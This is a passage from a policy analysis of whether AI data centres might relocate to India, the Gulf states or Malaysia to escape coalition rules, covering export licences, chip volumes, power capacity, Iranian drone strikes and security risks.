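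Indian companies can therefore import AI chips for their own data centres without a licence, as can American or British companies that build in India. BIS also removed the worldwide licence requirement that had been in the regulations, mostly unenforced, since the Diffusion Rule. Buyers with parent companies from China or other embargoed countries still need a licence, as do data centres that serve such customers above the threshold.

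Of the four countries most often discussed as destinations for leakage, India is thus the only one where a local company has the same access to chips as Microsoft. If chips were the main constraint, India would be the easiest place for a new operator with no American parent to build. But India could lose this advantage. The Commerce Secretary could add India to the five countries, and BIS says it will watch for governments that tolerate evasion. Possible penalties include new licence requirements, import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system.

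### Chip volumes for the Gulf

Gulf governments have negotiated access to US chips directly with Washington. The figures for how many chips American officials might allow come from licences, promises to grant licences and, for the largest figure, a press report of a preliminary understanding. The table converts each figure to power at two kilowatts per chip, as for a GB200.

| Host and date | Recipient | Chips | Power | Terms |
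|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, May 2025 (reported) | American companies and G42 | 500,000 a year, one-fifth of them for G42 | 1,000 MW a year | Preliminary agreement |
| UAE, November 2025 | G42 | Up to 35,000 | 70 MW | Security and reporting requirements |
| Saudi Arabia, November 2025 | Humain | Up to 35,000 | 70 MW | Security and reporting requirements |
| UAE, July 2026 | Eight American companies, G42, Core42, government agencies | No number stated | Not calculable | No licence; G42 and Core42 only until 6 April 2027 |
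| Qatar, November 2026 | QAI | Up to 100,000 through 2028 | 200 MW | Physical and remote security, customer checks |
| Qatar, November 2026 | Data centres run by American companies | Up to 200,000 through 2028 | 400 MW | Same as for QAI |

Reuters reported the May 2025 figure, and the US Department of Commerce announced the two authorisations of November 2025. G42 and Humain are AI companies with close ties to the Emirati and Saudi governments, respectively. Core42 is part of the G42 group. The Qatari figures come from the department's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026), which describes QAI as Qatar's national AI company.

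All the numbers are upper limits. A company may buy fewer chips than it is allowed, or the local electricity supply may limit how many it can run. Adding the rows together could count some chips twice, because G42's 35,000 may be part of the larger quantity reported six months earlier.

The power figures are probably too low for Qatar. The Commerce Department values the exports at "tens of billions of dollars", which means at least $20 billion. That is about $67,000 a chip if Qatar takes all 300,000, but at the usual $30 billion per gigawatt, computing equipment costs only $42,000 to $48,000 a chip. Either the press release overstates the exports' value or, more plausibly, Qatar expects newer chips that cost more and use more electricity. At four kilowatts each, 300,000 chips would need 1.2 GW instead of 600 MW.

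The Qatari deal would not allow much leakage. A one-gigawatt campus of GB200s needs about 500,000 chips, more than the whole country may receive in two years. American companies may install 200,000, and they have presumably earmarked some of those already. A project that left a member country because of its conditions could use only what remained of the allowance. To install more, the developer would need the US government to raise the limit, which it would have an obvious reason to refuse if it belonged to the coalition.

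The rules are now looser for the UAE. Since 10 July 2026, BIS has let named organisations there receive advanced chips without a licence (Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, 2026). The American companies that qualify are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, and their subsidiaries. Emirati government agencies also qualify, but state-owned companies do not automatically. BIS also intends to look favourably on applications involving the investor MGX.

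The published entries for these recipients contain no quantities. The 2025 agreement may still set an overall limit, but the visible constraint on a listed company is now its own supply of chips and power. Anthropic is not listed, although it could presumably rent capacity in the UAE from Amazon, which is listed. An unlisted company can ask BIS for approval, and the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide.

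G42 and Core42 have a less secure place on the list because their approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS acts. To keep it without a new application, they must become American companies by then. Varghese, in *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips*, describes the change as simplifying purchases by approved Emirati firms. That is accurate for now, but an Emirati company planning to open a campus in 2028 cannot count on the exemption to supply its chips.

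### Why American companies can move more easily

These rules sort companies mostly by nationality. Leaving aside buyers with parents in arms-embargoed countries, who need a licence everywhere, the position in late November 2026 was roughly this:

| Host | American companies | Local companies and those from allied countries |
|---|---|---|
| India | No licence | No licence |
| Malaysia | No licence, but the exporter reports | Licence |
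| UAE | No licence for the eight listed companies; others need approval | Licence, except for G42 and Core42 until April 2027 |
| Saudi Arabia | Licence | Licence |
| Qatar | Licence, within a ceiling of 200,000 chips | Licence, with a ceiling of 100,000 for QAI |

The five American companies that hold most of the world's AI compute are all on the Emirati list, so the companies with the most compute can also move it most easily. A British developer that wanted to escape British conditions by building its own site in Malaysia would first have to apply to the US government for permission. It could avoid applying by renting from an American cloud company in Johor.

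The companies that members would find hardest to regulate after a move, Malaysian and Emirati ones, also struggle to get chips. Export rules therefore steer leakage towards American operators, which only a coalition that includes the United States could count on supervising.

A licence exemption is valuable almost entirely because it saves time. BIS expects the Emirati exemption to eliminate about 50 licence applications a year and save $950 in paperwork. Based on the Carnegie Endowment's figures, a three-month delay costs a one-gigawatt site about $1.8 billion, unless the company can get its licence while it builds.

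Companies also have to guess what the rules will be when they need the chips. The Diffusion Rule was published in January 2025 and formally rescinded 22 months later, which is as long as a typical Emirati project takes from permits to completion. In between, BIS dropped the quotas, enforced a narrower set of licences and opened the UAE to a list of companies.

BIS can also act with almost no warning. The Emirati exemption took effect four days before its official publication, and the five-country licence requirement took effect on the day of publication. Neither went through public comment first, because export control rules are exempt from the usual US notice-and-comment requirement. The US government could therefore close a leakage route in days.

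Closing the route would leave chips in existing data centres working. Operators would feel the full effect when they wanted to replace those chips, which the Carnegie model assumes happens about four years after installation. Qatar's authorisation ends in 2028, so a site that opened that year would have no assurance of new chips in 2032. This makes long-lived campuses in licensed countries riskier than a comparison of opening dates suggests, and it gives the US government leverage over them for as long as American chips remain the best.

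### Trump's threat to tax data centres abroad

On 20 November 2026, the day after the new export rule took effect, President Trump threatened to put "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centres abroad, though he said they could still do so. *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that he had not yet discussed the idea with officials and did not say how the tax would work, whom it would cover or when it would start. He argued that China would otherwise take the data centres, and said his administration would not allow a proposed one in Finland.

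Domestic politics help explain the timing. Rainey notes that the Republicans had just done very badly in midterm elections in which many voters were hostile to rapid data-centre construction. News that restricted Nvidia chips had reached China was also recent. But a tax that keeps data centres in the United States would lead to more of the construction those voters opposed.

By early December the administration appears to have published no rate, order or draft law. A new tax would ordinarily need an act of Congress. The only concrete step that followed the threat favoured exports. Three days later, on 23 November, the Commerce Department announced the Qatari deal, which covers 200,000 chips for data centres that American companies run in Qatar, and presented the exports as a way to secure American leadership in AI.

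The two policies are hard to reconcile. A tax might exempt projects that Washington has negotiated with a host government, which would spare Qatar and the UAE but not Finland. Or the threat may have been an improvised remark that officials will quietly drop. The Gulf business publication MEED took the threat seriously, and its *Trump tax threat clouds Gulf data centre outlook* (2026) describes it as a risk to a $153 billion regional pipeline.

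Even a modest tax, if imposed, could cancel what a company saves by leaving. In the earlier example of a one-gigawatt site, a company under medium conditions saved $0.9 billion by moving to the UAE. A tax equal to 3% of a $30 billion campus would cancel that saving. Under strict conditions, the company saved $3.1 billion, and cancelling that would take a tax of just over 10%.

The possibility of a tax could also have some effect. A company that saw a one-in-four chance of a 20% tax would add $1.5 billion to the expected cost of the foreign site, which is enough to keep the project at home under medium conditions. A company that expected Gulf projects to be exempt would add much less.

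The tax would fall on the American companies that the export rules favour, while other companies would need licences, so together the two measures could prevent most leakage to Malaysia and the Gulf. If the United States were in a coalition, the tax would reduce leakage to non-members but also discourage American investment in other members, such as Finland. If it were outside, the tax would give American companies another reason to leave member countries for Texas, which would increase leakage to the United States, the largest non-member host.

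### Chinese chips as a substitute

American permission would matter much less if hosts could buy good enough chips from China. The main candidate is Huawei's Ascend series, but Chinese chips still lag well behind. China's shares of the world's AI chips and AI computing power imply that the average chip in China is about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere. Both shares include imported chips, so the comparison does not isolate the quality of Chinese-made chips.

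Supply is a bigger obstacle, though the available production figures are dated and come from interested parties or press reports. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026. It is unclear whether Huawei has met that target.

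A 910C has about 80% of the peak speed of an H100, so 600,000 of them equal about 480,000 H100s, or roughly 190,000 GB200s. If China had that many 910Cs and exported them all, they would provide less than two-thirds of the computing power that the United States has agreed to let Qatar buy, assuming that Qatar's chips are at least as good as GB200s.

China is unlikely to export many AI chips, because its own developers are short of computing power. In January 2026, the United States began to consider licences for sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, a generation older than the GB200. Shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what American customers receive, and the sales must not reduce the factory capacity available for American users' chips (Federal Register, 2026). Chinese interest in buying older American chips on these terms suggests that domestic production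 does not meet demand.

A frontier developer that left a member country would have legal reasons to avoid Chinese chips as well. In May 2025 BIS warned companies that using advanced Chinese AI chips, including specific Ascend models, risks violating American export controls. Penalties can include fines, prison and loss of export privileges, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. OpenAI or Microsoft would hardly take that risk to escape a three-month inspection. They would also have to adapt software they wrote for other chips.

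Chinese chips are a more realistic option for a host's own national AI programme, or for Chinese developers that lose access to rented American chips in Malaysia. Neither use would usually count as leakage, because those projects would not otherwise have been in member countries. But both could add to the compute outside the coalition's conditions, and a host with a second supplier would have less to fear from an American refusal.

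This could change within the lifetime of a data centre. If Huawei made 600,000 chips in 2026 and doubled its output every year, it would make 4.8 million in 2029, equivalent to about 3.8 million H100s even if the design did not improve. Controls on chip-making equipment and advanced memory make such growth difficult, and Huawei would still supply Chinese buyers first. A coalition could probably rely on American chip licences to limit leakage for the next two or three years, but the licences may be less effective in the 2030s.

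## Capacity and risk in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar

Eight American companies can now send chips to the UAE without a licence, but they can use the chips only in buildings with power and cooling ready. State-backed companies in the UAE and Saudi Arabia have announced more than 11 GW of AI data centres, of which very little was running in early December 2026.

### What is running and what is only planned

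The Gulf's existing data centres mostly serve banks, telecoms firms and ordinary cloud customers. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie estimates that all the data centres in the UAE used about 3 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), an article from a press-release service. That is an average of about 340 MW. Saudi capacity grew from 68 MW in 2021 to 467 MW in the first quarter of 2026, according to official data reported in *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026). More than 60 facilities share those 467 MW, so they average under 8 MW each.

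| Site | Status, early December 2026 | Capacity | Owner or developer | Intended users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate UAE, first phase | Built, in commissioning | 200 MW | G42 | OpenAI, Oracle, Emirati customers |
| Stargate UAE, the rest | Next phase starting | 800 MW | G42 | Same |
| Ajman, UAE | Nearly finished | 100 MW | G42 (Khazna) | Not stated |
| Rest of the UAE–US campus | Announced, under redesign | 4,000 MW | G42 | US hyperscalers and approved cloud firms |
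| Al-Ain, UAE | Framework agreement | 200 MW | Centix Global AI | Not stated |
| Humain contract with Al Moammar, Saudi Arabia | Contract awarded, in phases | 250 MW | Humain | Not stated |
| Oxagon, Saudi Arabia, first part | Under construction | 100 MW | Humain and DataVolt | Nebius, up to 50 MW |
| Oxagon, the rest | Planned | 1,400 MW | Humain and DataVolt | Not stated |
| Riyadh, Saudi Arabia | Out to tender | 100 MW, perhaps 200 | Humain | Not stated |
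| Qatar | Chips authorised | About 600 MW of chips | QAI and US companies | Not stated |

The UAE–US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi is the largest of these projects. G42 is building it, and American companies are to help operate it. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) gives its planned capacity as 5 GW. The first gigawatt, called Stargate UAE, is a $30 billion project whose first 200 MW were due to come online in 2026. On 8 December Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported that the two buildings for the first 200 MW were complete. Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* adds that the site is entering commissioning, the testing of power, cooling and equipment before customers can use it. The first 200 MW therefore had finished buildings but was not yet operating about nineteen months after the two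 presidents unveiled the campus, which is roughly in line with the 22 months that the Carnegie Endowment's model allows for a typical Emirati project.

Khazna, G42's data-centre company, is close to delivering a site in Ajman that is smaller than the campus. Another smaller site, in Al-Ain, has only a framework agreement, according to MEED's *UAE firm plans 200MW AI data centre campus in Al-Ain* (2026).

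Saudi plans centre on Humain, a state-backed AI company that the kingdom's Public Investment Fund set up in May 2025. In September 2026 Humain was aiming for 1.9 GW by 2030 and over 6 GW by 2034. Two months later, Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) gave the 2030 target as 3 GW. Humain has contracted for much less. In August it raised a building contract with Al Moammar Information Systems from 50 to 250 MW (Asharq Al-Awsat's *HUMAIN Project Gets a Boost as Al-Moammar Adds 200 MW* (2026)). At Oxagon, on the Red Sea coast, Humain and the developer DataVolt have started work on the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW (MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026)). A further 100 MW in Riyadh, with an option to double it, was still out to tender in October (MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026)).

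Humain also has agreements with technology companies, including a 500 MW framework with xAI, up to 1 GW with AMD and Cisco, up to 1 GW with the Saudi telecoms company stc, and 84 MW with Nvidia. These total about 2.6 GW, but many are frameworks, and several may end up in the same buildings. Evertiq's *AMD Instinct AI infrastructure goes live in Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that Humain's first AMD-based machines, the firmest part of the total, are already serving customers, with up to 250 MW more planned from 2027. The Nvidia plan includes 50 MW for an unnamed American customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). The Dutch cloud company Nebius has signed a preliminary agreement for up to 50 MW at Oxagon, with first operations planned for the fourth quarter of 2027, according to Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain’s first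 customer for AI giga campus at Neom* (2026).

Qatar is the hardest of the three to measure, because the public figures are for chips and money rather than power capacity. The chips Washington has authorised would need roughly 600 MW. In December 2025 QAI and the Canadian investor Brookfield announced a $20 billion joint venture for AI infrastructure in Qatar and elsewhere. At $30 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for about 670 MW if they spent all of it in Qatar.

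Public descriptions of these sites seldom specify whether they are for training or inference, but most hints suggest inference. The Commerce Department promoted the Abu Dhabi campus as a base for fast service to the nearly half of the world's population that lives within 3,200 km. A round trip over a straight fibre of that length takes about 32 milliseconds, which is fast enough even for voice. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, described Stargate UAE as a way to connect Emirati agencies and businesses to advanced models. *Saudi Arabian data center firm races to export compute from NEOM* (Martin, 2026) reports that DataVolt's site in NEOM, the Saudi development zone that contains Oxagon, is meant for exporting compute. A site intended for foreign customers from the start would be a natural destination for leakage. The same chips can train models or run them, so a tenant could switch between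 the two without altering the building.

### Electricity supply

One gigawatt of computing equipment needs more than a gigawatt of electricity. IT Business Net puts the design overhead of modern Emirati data centres at 18%, so the 1 GW Stargate UAE would draw 1.18 GW and the full 5 GW campus 5.9 GW. Running continuously, they would use 10.3 and 51.7 TWh a year. The UAE used 173 TWh in 2025, so the campus would add 30%. *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) puts the increase at a quarter. Both figures can be right, because 5 GW without the overhead would use 43.8 TWh a year, or 25%.

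The UAE's only nuclear plant, Barakah, has a capacity of 5.6 GW and supplies about a quarter of the country's electricity. The full campus would therefore need slightly more than Barakah's entire output, which other customers already use.

The grid has to meet demand on the hottest afternoons, so annual totals are a poor guide to whether it can cope. The UAE average is about 20 GW (173 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours), but air conditioning pushes summer demand far higher. If the peak is one and a half times the average (an assumption, but a modest one for a desert country), it is about 30 GW, and the full campus would raise it by a fifth.

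Grid operators also keep a reserve margin, which is spare capacity for breakdowns and unexpected demand:

reserve margin = (dependable generating capacity − peak demand) ÷ peak demand

With a 15% margin, each gigawatt of computing equipment needs 1.18 × 1.15 ≈ 1.36 GW of dependable generation. Stargate UAE therefore needs about 1.4 GW and the full campus 6.8 GW. Existing spare capacity may cover Stargate UAE, but the full campus would almost certainly require new power stations.

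Forecasts of electricity demand from Emirati data centres may be too low. In March 2026 Wood Mackenzie projected that the country's data centres would use just over 6 TWh in 2030, and the Abu Dhabi utility EWEC has used a similar figure. Stargate UAE alone would use 7.2 TWh if it ran at 70% of capacity. If EWEC orders power stations based on the lower figure, the later phases of the campus will be delayed by a lack of electricity or will need their own supply.

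Saudi Arabia has a much larger grid. It delivered 160.5 TWh in the first half of 2025, according to IT Business Net's *Gigawatts Are Announced. Megawatts Must Be Energized* (2026), or about 321 TWh a year at that rate. The national target of 1.5 GW of data centres by 2030 would use about 13 TWh a year, or 4% of that total. Even Humain's full 6.6 GW pipeline for 2034 would use 18%. These percentages are probably a little high, because the first-half figure excludes July and August.

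In Saudi Arabia, the bottleneck is connecting sites to the grid. Each large load needs studies, a connection point and usually a bigger substation, and transformers take two to four years to arrive. Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) describes two loans to Humain that a state infrastructure fund signed in November. One, of up to $293 million, is for GPUs with a load of about 25 MW, and the other, of up to $373 million, is for substations and lines that could serve 1 GW. Computing equipment usually costs $21 billion to $24 billion per gigawatt, or $525 million to $600 million for 25 MW, so the first loan covers only about half the GPU project. Saudi Arabia may soon have far more grid capacity ready for AI than chips to use it.

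Qatar's grid is much smaller, with a summer peak of roughly 10 GW. With cooling, the 600 MW of authorised chips would add about 0.7 GW, or 7%, to that peak, and newer chip models could double the increase. Qatar has one of the world's largest gas reserves, so it would have the fuel to meet this demand, but it would still need the power stations.

### Sunlight, gas and desert heat

The Abu Dhabi campus is supposed to use nuclear, solar and gas power. Solar is cheap in the Gulf, but a data centre that serves customers or trains a model runs all night. Over a full day, panels in the Gulf produce about a quarter of what they would produce in constant full sun. A steady 1 GW therefore needs at least 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4 GW of panels, plus batteries to cover about fourteen hours of darkness and weak sun:

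1 GW × 14 hours = 14 gigawatt-hours (GWh)

Real projects need more than this, because batteries lose some energy and panels produce less when they are dusty and on short winter days. Masdar, Abu Dhabi's state-owned renewable energy company, announced a plant of this kind in January 2025, with 5.2 GW of panels and 19 GWh of batteries to supply a steady 1 GW. Running the full 5.9 GW campus this way would require almost six such plants.

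The alternative is to burn gas at night. The panels then save fuel, but the country still needs enough gas plants to carry the whole load after sunset. An efficient plant turns about 55% of the gas's energy into electricity. Stargate UAE would need about 170 million cubic feet of gas a day if it ran on gas alone. The full campus would need about 850 million, roughly two-fifths of the 2 billion cubic feet or so that the UAE imports from Qatar each day through the Dolphin pipeline. The UAE also has its own gas and is developing more, but using it for data centres leaves less to export or use elsewhere.

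New gas plants also need turbines, and Brookings describes the turbine supply chain as constrained even for American developers who generate power on site. Gulf utilities buy from the same few manufacturers. If a turbine ordered in early 2027 takes three years to arrive and another year to install, it will start running in 2031. Generation for 2028 must therefore come from plants already under construction or from solar with batteries, which is faster to build.

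Hot weather makes data centres and power stations less efficient at the same time. Liquid cooling carries heat from the chips to the outside air, but a simple radiator cannot cool water below the air temperature. On a 45 °C afternoon, operators need chillers, which use a lot of electricity, or evaporation, which uses water that the Gulf states mostly get from desalination. Evaporation also works poorly in humid coastal air. Gas turbines produce perhaps 15% to 20% less power at 45 °C than at their standard rating temperature of 15 °C.

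The 18% overhead is an annual average, so it understates demand in summer. If it rose to 40% on an August afternoon, a 1 GW cluster would draw 1.4 GW just when households were using the most air conditioning. This has little effect on a developer's profits, since a hot climate reduces the value of a $100 billion site by only about $600 million in the Carnegie model. The burden on the grid is greater because it needs enough capacity to meet peak demand.

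### Headroom in 2028 and 2030

Headroom means what a host could add beyond the capacity it has already planned and committed. A campus that leaves a member country has to fit into that remainder, or take space that someone else had expected to use. A simple estimate is

headroom = capacity the host can build per year × years available − committed capacity still to build

and zero if the result is negative. The calculation here runs from December 2026, which leaves two years to the end of 2028 and four to the end of 2030. Committed capacity means projects with construction or a firm contract behind them. For the UAE that is the remaining 800 MW of Stargate UAE, leaving aside the 300 MW that are finished or nearly so. For Saudi Arabia it is the 250 MW contract and the first 100 MW at Oxagon.

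The yearly building rates are assumptions, though each has some basis. The UAE's low rate of 200 MW is close to its recent pace of 300 MW completed or nearly completed in nineteen months. Its high rate of 1,000 MW matches the 500,000 chips a year in the preliminary agreement of May 2025, and its middle rate is half that, or 500 MW. Saudi Arabia's low rate of 100 MW is about its yearly pace from 2021 to 2025. The middle rate of 250 MW would bring it just short of its national target for 2030, and the high rate of 750 MW would give Humain its 3 GW.

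The chip authorisation sets the limit for Qatar, allowing American companies to install about 400 MW there through 2028. The low case assumes that they have already allotted all of this capacity, the middle case half, and the high case none. For 2030, the calculation assumes that Washington renews the authorisation at the same rate.

| Host | Low, middle and high building rate (MW a year) | Committed, still to build | Headroom by end of 2028 (GW) | Headroom by end of 2030 (GW) |
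|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | 200, 500, 1,000 | 800 MW | 0, 0.2, 1.2 | 0, 1.2, 3.2 |
| Saudi Arabia | 100, 250, 750 | 350 MW | 0, 0.15, 1.15 | 0.05, 0.65, 2.65 |
| Qatar | Limited by chips | Included in the cases | 0, 0.2, 0.4 | 0, 0.4, 0.8 |
| Total | | | 0, 0.55, 2.75 | 0.05, 2.25, 6.65 |

In the middle case, the three countries together could take about half a gigawatt of displaced capacity, or half a frontier campus, by the end of 2028, and slightly more than two campuses by the end of 2030. The range is very wide because small changes in the building rate have large effects once the committed projects are finished.

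The UAE would struggle to power the high case, which gives it 4.3 GW of new computing capacity by 2030, including the 300 MW already built or nearly finished. That capacity needs 4.3 × 1.36 ≈ 5.8 GW of dependable generation within four years, slightly more than a second Barakah nuclear plant would provide. The middle case needs 3.1 GW, which looks feasible if Abu Dhabi's solar and battery projects are finished on time. The Saudi figures depend on licences rather than power. Humain's public authorisation of 35,000 chips covers only about 70 MW, less than it is already building at Oxagon.

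A company that needs capacity quickly could also rent committed space that has no tenant. Nebius has reserved at most half of the first 100 MW at Oxagon, and the grid connections that Humain is financing could serve 1 GW. Such space could absorb some compute before any of the headroom in the table exists, although a Saudi user might have to wait longer as a result.

### The drone strikes of March 2026

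On 1 March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services data centres, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli air strikes in a war that had begun in February. Brookings reports that the attacks damaged the structures, cut off power and set off fire-suppression systems, whose water caused further damage. Iranian state media claimed that the Revolutionary Guards chose the Bahrain site because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

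Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, more than six months later, according to a Reuters investigation carried by The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). This shows that a few cheap drones can cause a problem that one of the world's richest companies cannot fix in six months, though it does not mean that all three sites were offline throughout, since a service can be disrupted while most of its machines work. A frontier campus may be even more fragile, because losing its cooling or its main transformers would stop every chip, and a new transformer can take years to arrive.

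In April the Iranian armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and showed a map of its location. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and was attacked by Iran during the war. Being near the base may give the data centre better air defence, but it also puts it close to an existing Iranian target.

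Emirati officials have since been revising the campus. Six people described the changes to Reuters, and four said the single 26-square-kilometre site would probably become a network of data centres across the country. The first phase is to continue with some added protection. For the rest, officials are considering underground halls, sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, and extra backup power and cooling. G42 said work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the project's details.

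Spreading the campus across several sites need not prevent training. The UAE is only a few hundred kilometres across, so signals between sites would take a few milliseconds, and Microsoft already links sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta that are much farther apart. But each site needs its own grid connection, fibre and guards. Each would also hold a copy of the model, so spreading out the chips to protect them from missiles gives thieves more places to steal the model. Underground halls are vulnerable too, because the equipment that releases their heat has to stay on the surface.

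### Insurance, financing and later investment

Ordinary property insurance usually excludes acts of war, so the owner of a Gulf campus has to buy separate war cover, bear the risk itself or persuade the host government to bear it. The premiums that data-centre owners in the region now pay do not appear to be public, but we can calculate the premium that would cancel the savings from moving there. In the earlier example of a one-gigawatt site, moving from the United States to the UAE saved $0.9 billion under medium conditions and $3.1 billion under strict ones. Dividing by 8.4 gives yearly savings of about $107 million and $369 million. On a $30 billion campus, a war premium of 0.36% a year would cancel the savings under medium conditions, and a premium of 1.2% would cancel them under strict conditions.

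Lost revenue could be a bigger problem than repairs. A newly opened one-gigawatt site earns nearly $2 billion a month, so a complete six-month shutdown would cost up to $12 billion. If a developer saw an 8% chance of such a shutdown early in the site's life, the expected loss would cancel out the benefit of avoiding medium conditions. For strict conditions, the chance would have to be about 26%. The example already allowed for a war that delayed construction, but not for damage to an operating site.

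A Gulf government could remove much of this cost by guaranteeing to cover the campus's losses from an attack. The guarantee would be least reliable when the developer needed it most, because a war that damaged data centres would probably also reduce the government's oil and gas income.

So far the strikes have changed designs more than they have stopped projects. State-backed firms continued work on the Abu Dhabi campus after taking measures to protect workers at the height of the war, according to الاقتصادية's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), and Humain says its plans are on schedule. The Nebius and Nvidia agreements both came in October. *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed a series of agreements in Abu Dhabi and that regional funds were discussing joining a financing round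 of $20 billion to $30 billion.

These deals are weaker evidence of confidence than they seem. OpenAI's agreements cover energy, investment and public services, but do not commit it to training models in the UAE. Nebius's deal is preliminary. A company could also have dropped the Gulf from its list of possible sites after March without any public record of the decision.

Much of the new money also comes from the Saudi state. A state fund is the lender in the November loans, and the state-controlled oil company Aramco has bought 49% of Humain and is contributing about $2.6 billion in cash. Humain also wants to raise $2.5 billion from global and local investors and to list its shares by 2029. Hancock quotes an adviser who links the listing to the Public Investment Fund's demand that its companies rely less on state money, so the search for outside capital may have little to do with the war.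 Private investors' willingness to accept these risks, and the interest rate they demand, will be a better test than any state loan.

Humain's planned venture fund shows how the Gulf's sovereign capital can still attract compute to the region. Its chief executive says the fund will invest only in companies that agree to use Saudi data centres for part of their computing or to employ people in the kingdom. A start-up that accepted those terms would move some of its work to Saudi Arabia regardless of the rules in its home country, so that work would belong in the baseline.

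### Theft, local law and dependence

For the company that owns a data center, missile strikes are probably the worst of the risks that Brookings lists, but for a developer with an unreleased model, theft of the weights is worse. A developer that keeps a backup on another continent would lose time and equipment in a strike but could resume training wherever it had spare chips, whereas nobody can get stolen weights back.

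The host government can use local law to gain access to a data center without breaking in. Brookings notes that even close allies can have legal powers over data that conflict with American interests, so this concern is not limited to the Gulf. But power in Abu Dhabi is unusually concentrated. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who controls G42, is also the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother. If Emirati security officials wanted access to a building, the developer could not count on G42, its landlord, to resist. An American operator can encrypt its data and hire its own staff, but G42 would still have built the site.

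Dependence develops more slowly. Stargate UAE's 1 GW equals more than half the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025. OpenAI is unlikely to use the whole site, and it plans at least 10 GW with Nvidia, which may include the UAE, so the site's share of its capacity should be much lower. But a developer that placed a large part of its training in one foreign country would find it hard to defy that country's government. Brookings compares the problem to the world's reliance on Taiwan for chips, though it accepts that AI data centres are unlikely to become as concentrated. It also warns that Washington might take on new commitments to defend the sites.

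The UAE also depends on the United States, because its data centres need new American chips every few years. Seizing a campus would end that supply, so open confiscation is unlikely. The threat of losing chips does much less to deter espionage, which the United States might never detect.

Brookings holds that none of these risks necessarily rules out foreign sites, and that governments should decide which kinds of work can go to which countries. It also doubts that defences can stop a long campaign of cheap drones, and points out that no agreement with a host can guarantee a site's physical safety. (Google.org, the charitable arm of a company that may send chips to the UAE without a licence, helps fund the research.)

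### The argument over frontier training in the Gulf

Gulf governments present themselves as partners who can supply what the United States lacks. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's American data centres in return for advanced chips. It also promised strict measures against diversion, worked with Washington on customer checks, and reserved the campus's computing for American hyperscalers and approved cloud providers. These commitments resemble the light conditions that an allied coalition might adopt. G42 has also held preliminary talks about selling a majority stake to American companies, a sale that would help it keep access to chips.

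The argument is stronger because building in the United States is getting harder. AGSI cites an International Energy Agency estimate that grid constraints could delay around 20% of planned data centres worldwide. If an American site would open two years late, an Emirati one that opens on time is worth a great deal, even with the cost of air defence. Supporters can also argue that refusing to build in the Gulf would leave its governments to buy from China, though Chinese suppliers could not offer anything comparable for the next few years.

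Critics can accept most of this and still object to frontier training in the Gulf. The region's best commercial arguments are its closeness to customers in South Asia and Africa and its own governments' demand for AI, but these apply to inference on released models. Pretraining gains nothing from being near users. Doing it in the Gulf puts the most valuable and least replaceable secrets in a region where Iran has already hit data centres, on land that the host's security chief effectively controls. Daniel Benaim, a former American official responsible for the Arabian Peninsula, called the war an "economic earthquake" for states that had marketed themselves as safe havens, and he considers stronger protection vital.

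Most of these objections also apply to using compute in the Gulf to generate attempts for reinforcement learning, because that work needs current copies of an unreleased model.

The security problem also reduces what a company would gain by leaving a coalition. Medium conditions would require guards, vetting and secure equipment, at an assumed cost of $0.84 billion over the life of a one-gigawatt site. A careful developer would want at least as much protection in Abu Dhabi, and spending the same amount there would reduce the saving from moving from $0.9 billion to less than $0.1 billion, before any war premium. Strict conditions would still give developers a reason to move, because much of their cost comes from waiting for approval, which moving would avoid. The Gulf is therefore most attractive to developers who want to avoid the approval of training runs, although training is the work they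 have the strongest security reasons to keep out of the region.

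## Capacity in Malaysia and India

A developer that finds the Gulf too exposed to Iranian drones could build in Malaysia or India instead. Malaysia has already accepted projects that Singapore turned away, and India is the only likely destination where a British or Indian company can install American AI chips without a licence. Neither country appears to have a one-gigawatt AI campus in operation.

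### Johor's data centres and their tenants

Johor had roughly 875 MW of working data centres in July 2026. This figure is calculated from an estimate by the property consultancy JLL, reported in AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026), that projects under construction or planned would raise the state's capacity eightfold, to 7,000 MW.

National totals vary enormously depending on what they count.

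| Stage | Projects | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Approved by the government, November 2026 | 117 | about 23.5 GW |
| Supply agreement with Tenaga Nasional | 59 | 8.3 GW |
| Completed | 36 | 4.5 GW |
| Electricity actually drawn, first quarter of 2026 | 36 | 1.05 GW |

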